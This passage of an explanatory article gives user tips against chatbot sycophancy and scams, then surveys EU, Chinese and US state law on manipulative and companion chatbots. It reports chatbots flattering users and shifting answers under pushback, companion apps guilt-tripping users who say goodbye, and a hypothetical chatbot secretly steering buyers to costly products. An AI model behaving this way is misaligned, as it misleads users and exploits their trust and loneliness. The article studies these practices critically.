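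After describing a quarrel, a user can ask the chatbot to put the other person's side as strongly as possible, or she can describe the quarrel again as if she were the other person. A model can argue convincingly for almost anything, so the new answer is useful mainly for showing what the first one left out. Asking important questions in a new conversation with memory turned off also helps, because models may answer differently after someone has confided in them. If the chatbot changes its answer when she objects, she can ask what new fact justified the change. Anthropic found sycophancy in 18 per cent of guidance conversations where people pushed back, and in 9 per cent of those where they didn't.

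Users can check a chatbot's claims outside the chat with a source it didn't supply, for example by typing in a bank's address instead of following a link, or by asking a pharmacist about a dose. A second chatbot is a weaker check, since it may have learned the same mistake from similar text. When shopping, users can also ask for the cheapest suitable option. In one test, a short request nearly eliminated overpriced flight recommendations.

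Users can reduce the risk by waiting at least a day before acting on any request for money or secrets, and by telling someone who has never taken part in the conversation. Waiting alone is not enough, because romance-baiting scammers are willing to spend weeks on a victim. A friend who hears the whole story at once may see what the victim missed while receiving one kind message at a time. A successful small withdrawal doesn't prove that an investment is real.

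It also helps if users ask whether the chatbot needs a fact before they share it. The woman with the savings account could have asked what each account paid on every £1,000, done the multiplication herself and kept her balance private. She could then have looked up the rates on the banks' own websites and opened the account a day later, if it was still the best one.

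## What the law requires

Most of the measures companies take are voluntary, and a company can drop them when they cost it money. Laws in the European Union, China and some American states now make a few of them compulsory. These laws ban some kinds of manipulation, require chatbots to identify themselves as AI, and give companion apps extra duties, but they don't forbid a chatbot to be friendly. Older consumer law also applies, especially to hidden advertising.

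### Manipulation

The EU's AI Act has banned two kinds of harmful influence since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulative techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of vulnerable people. Fines for breaking either ban can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

According to *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, a practice breaks Article 5(1)(a) only if it meets several conditions at once. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. People must then make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it.

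Article 5(1)(b) applies when a system exploits a vulnerability that comes from someone's age, disability or specific social or economic situation, even if it uses no manipulative technique. The system must also distort the person's behaviour, and significant harm must be likely. According to the non-binding *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, loneliness does not count as a specific social or economic situation because anyone can experience it, but exploiting it may still break Article 5(1)(a).

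The word "purposefully" suggests that the ban applies only if someone intended to manipulate. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says it applies even without that intention. The Act's preamble partly supports this, since it states that the significant harm need not be intended. The question matters because a chatbot can learn manipulative replies in training without anyone asking for them.

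Suppose a user says goodbye to a companion app, it replies "I exist solely for you", and she stays. The appeal to guilt is plausibly a manipulative technique, and she hadn't planned to stay. But De Freitas and colleagues found that this line delayed people by only 26 seconds, and a delay that short is not significant harm.

The case would be stronger if the app did this every night for a year and she lost sleep and then her job, because the preamble covers harm that accumulates over time. A regulator would still have to show that the app's replies, rather than the unhappiness that brought her to the app, caused these losses. That would be hard to prove, since even Kirk's month-long trial found no measurable effect on emotional health or loneliness. If the user were 13, the regulator would not have to prove a manipulative technique under Article 5(1)(b), but would still have to prove the harm.

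Now suppose a warm assistant wrongly tells a user that she can safely double the dose of a medicine. She believes the advice, partly because the assistant has been kind to her, and ends up in hospital. The harm is much greater than in the first case, but the ban probably does not apply, because the assistant made a mistake rather than using a technique, and ordinary warmth does not count as manipulation. A regulator would have a better argument if the company had found that warmth made people accept wrong answers and had kept it for that reason.

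A user harmed by an AI system might be able to claim compensation under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The user would not have to prove that the maker was negligent. The Directive covers physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not purely financial losses, so it would not help someone whose chatbot had recommended a poor savings account.

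The ban fits a chatbot with a hidden aim much better. If a company secretly told its chatbot to steer people towards bad and expensive products, as Sabour and colleagues did with hypothetical purchases, a regulator could cite the instructions as evidence of deception and customers' bills as evidence of harm.

### Labelling

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. A regulation adopted in July postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI to December 2027 but left the substance of the labelling duties unchanged, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* points out that Article 50 contains four obligations and that one system can trigger several. In the table, a provider is whoever develops a system or markets it under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses one.

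| Duty | Who has it | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system | Provider | It is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person |
| Mark synthetic sound, images, video and text so that software can detect them | Provider | Tools that help with standard editing or barely change what the user put in |
| Tell people when a system reads their emotions or categorises them from biometric data | Deployer | None for ordinary businesses |
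| Disclose deepfakes, and AI-written text published to inform the public | Deployer | Text that a person has reviewed and someone takes editorial responsibility for, with a lighter duty for art and satire |

(All four duties also have exceptions for detecting or investigating crime.)

The first duty matters most for rapport. People must get the information clearly, no later than their first interaction with the system, but Article 50 doesn't require anyone to repeat it. A company that openly advertises AI girlfriends could argue that it needs no notice because it is obvious that users are talking to an AI. The dating apps that ran on Claude could not have argued this in Europe, since their operators claimed that everyone on them was human.

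The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Its duty on emotion recognition therefore doesn't cover a chatbot that works out from typed messages that someone is sad and becomes more tender in response.

The disclosure rules don't work on fraudsters, because someone who is already committing a crime won't add a label that would ruin it. Article 50 is also poorly suited to how scam workers use AI. When a worker pastes a reply from ChatGPT into WhatsApp, the person interacting with ChatGPT is the worker, who knows it is an AI. The victim is texting a human who uses AI to write his messages. The worker has no duty to disclose this under the fourth rule either, because a private romantic message is not text published to inform the public.

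### Companion chatbots

California, New York and China have rules specifically for chatbots that people form relationships with. New York's have applied since November 2025, California's since January 2026 and China's since 15 July 2026.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), known as SB 243, defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help.

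New York instead defines the systems it covers by their design. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* (New York State Legislature) covers those designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. *Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025) sets out the rule on reminders, and *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025) sets out the rule on suicide and self-harm.

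China's rules apply to services that simulate human personality, thinking and communication in continuous emotional interaction, according to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026). Five government bodies issued the rules. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* says that providers must assess a service's safety and report to the provincial internet regulator before launch. They must do both again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

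The Chinese government consulted on draft rules for anthropomorphic AI services from December 2025 and adopted the rules in April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services*. The draft addressed rapport unusually directly by prohibiting "emotional traps" that lead users into unreasonable decisions and prohibiting services from obstructing a user who wants to leave. Entries marked "draft" in the next table come from that version, and the adopted wording may differ.

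| | California (SB 243) | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that it is an AI | If a reasonable person would be misled, and always for known minors | To everyone at the start, at most once a day | To everyone (draft) |
| Reminders | For known minors, every three hours, to take a break and that it is an AI | For everyone, every three hours, that it is not human | For everyone after two hours' continuous use, to take a break (draft) |
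| Suicide and self-harm | A published protocol, including referral to crisis services | A protocol to detect such statements and refer users to crisis services | A person takes over the conversation and contacts a guardian or emergency contact (draft) |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Internet regulators and other agencies |

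A general assistant can fall outside these rules even when someone uses it as a friend. New York excludes systems primarily designed and marketed for research, technical help or greater efficiency, and the maker of an office assistant could rely on this exclusion no matter how many users confide in the assistant. China's rules apply to services that offer continuous emotional interaction, and a company could say its assistant does not. California's definition is harder to avoid, because its exclusion covers only bots used solely for the excluded purposes. This affects many people, since most companionship use in Kirk's survey involved general-purpose products.

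SB 243 could also apply too broadly, to assistants that nobody would call companions. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* gives the hypothetical example of a hotel's virtual concierge so likeable that guests keep chatting and book longer stays. The law firm warned that SB 243 could make such an assistant a legal risk.

### California's stricter rules for children

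In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a further law that regulates many of the signs of friendship themselves. It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The full text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). From 1 July 2027, companies that let under-18s use a companion chatbot must take reasonable measures to stop it from doing any of the following with them, among other things:

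- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- expressing romantic interest
- flattering the child out of proportion to the context
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to come back often
- presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support

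A chatbot that told a child "I exist solely for you" would probably break more than one of these rules, and a public prosecutor wouldn't have to prove significant harm, as they would under the EU ban. The penalty is up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can also sue, but they must show actual harm, and emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress.

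Default settings that only a parent can change will limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day. They will also turn off notifications and memory between conversations, with some leeway on memory for those aged 16 and 17. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that companies must alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. But under the text of the law, when the threat is credible and imminent, companies can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line.

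The new law also leaves a gap, apparently by accident. It deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, including the three-hour reminder, and does not delay the deletion. Californian laws normally take effect on 1 January of the next year, so the old duties would end six months before the new ones begin.

New York's *General Business Law* now also lists an Article 48, which prohibits unsafe companion features for minors.

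### Hidden advertising and broken promises

Consumer law applies whether or not a product is a companion. In the savings example, the woman's best legal protection might be the rules on advertising. If a bank had paid for the recommendation and the chatbot did not disclose this, EU law could treat it as a misleading omission and American law as a deceptive practice. Someone would first have to discover the payment, but the woman would then need to show only that it was hidden and likely to matter to a typical customer, not that three weeks of sympathy had changed her mind.

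In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the national ban on unfair or deceptive practices. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI to provide information about their companion chatbots. It asked how the companies make money from users' engagement, produce replies, and develop and approve characters, and was particularly interested in the effects on children. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry without a specific law enforcement purpose, and the inquiry does not appear to have led to enforcement action so far.

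If the FTC brought a case over guilt-tripping farewells, it would face an obstacle much like the EU's. A practice is unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A company would argue that users could have avoided any injury by closing the app.

State attorneys general have been more active, mainly over Character.AI. Several investigated the company after a 2024 lawsuit over a child's death and found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company has since restricted minors' access to some features, but the states point out that the restrictions are voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them.

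By late November, 42 attorneys general were opposing the auction of Character.AI users' chats. They argued that the company had promised never to sell this data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). This argument avoids most of the difficulties of proving manipulation, because it requires proof only of a promise and a breach.

### Proposals

In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in the US Congress. It would ban AI companions for minors, make companies verify users' ages, and require chatbots to state at the start of a conversation, and every 30 minutes, that they are not human. The bill lapses if Congress has not passed it by early January 2027.

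The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act on manipulative and addictive design. It could cover farewell tactics even where they don't meet the AI Act's test of significant harm. In November 2025, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, unless parents consent.

### Free expression, vague rules and adults' choice

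Rules on what a chatbot may say raise questions about free speech. Requiring a chatbot to state truthfully that it is an AI interferes little with anyone's expression. Banning it from claiming to have feelings goes further, because the ban could prevent a 17-year-old from talking to a fictional character who is sad. American courts have not decided how far the constitution protects a chatbot's words. In May 2025, a federal judge in the 2024 lawsuit against Character.AI said she was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. The parties later settled, so no higher court ruled on the question.

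Vagueness is a more practical objection. A company has to decide whether "wonderful" is excessive praise for a 12-year-old's poem, and the safest course is to build a chatbot that praises nothing. The rule against encouraging reliance for emotional support could also make companies cut short a conversation that a frightened child needs, although the law expressly allows information about abuse, neglect and bullying. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reports that some child-safety advocates complain that a vague definition invites disputes, which companies could use to avoid their duties.

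In 2025, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversations, among other things. In his veto message, printed in the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), he feared that the bill could in effect ban minors from using such products. Some industry groups had come to support SB 243 as the milder alternative, according to Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, while others opposed both bills.

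The dispute continued over the 2026 legislation. *AB 2023*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a parallel bill, records one group's objection that the costs would fall too heavily on startups and another's that the bill did too little for children. Adam's Law partly meets the first objection by exempting companies with revenue under $500 million from independent audits until 2032. This probably covers most specialist companion apps.

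Adults have their own reasons to object. New York law requires that they get reminders every three hours, whether or not they want them, and the reminders may not help. In California, a company must either determine users' ages, using information from their device's operating system, or give everyone the protections meant for children. If it does the latter, adults could face a one-hour limit and a companion that forgets them until the company knows they are not children. Some adults would rather accept these restrictions than let the company learn their age, but others may feel that the state has no business deciding how long they talk to a chatbot.
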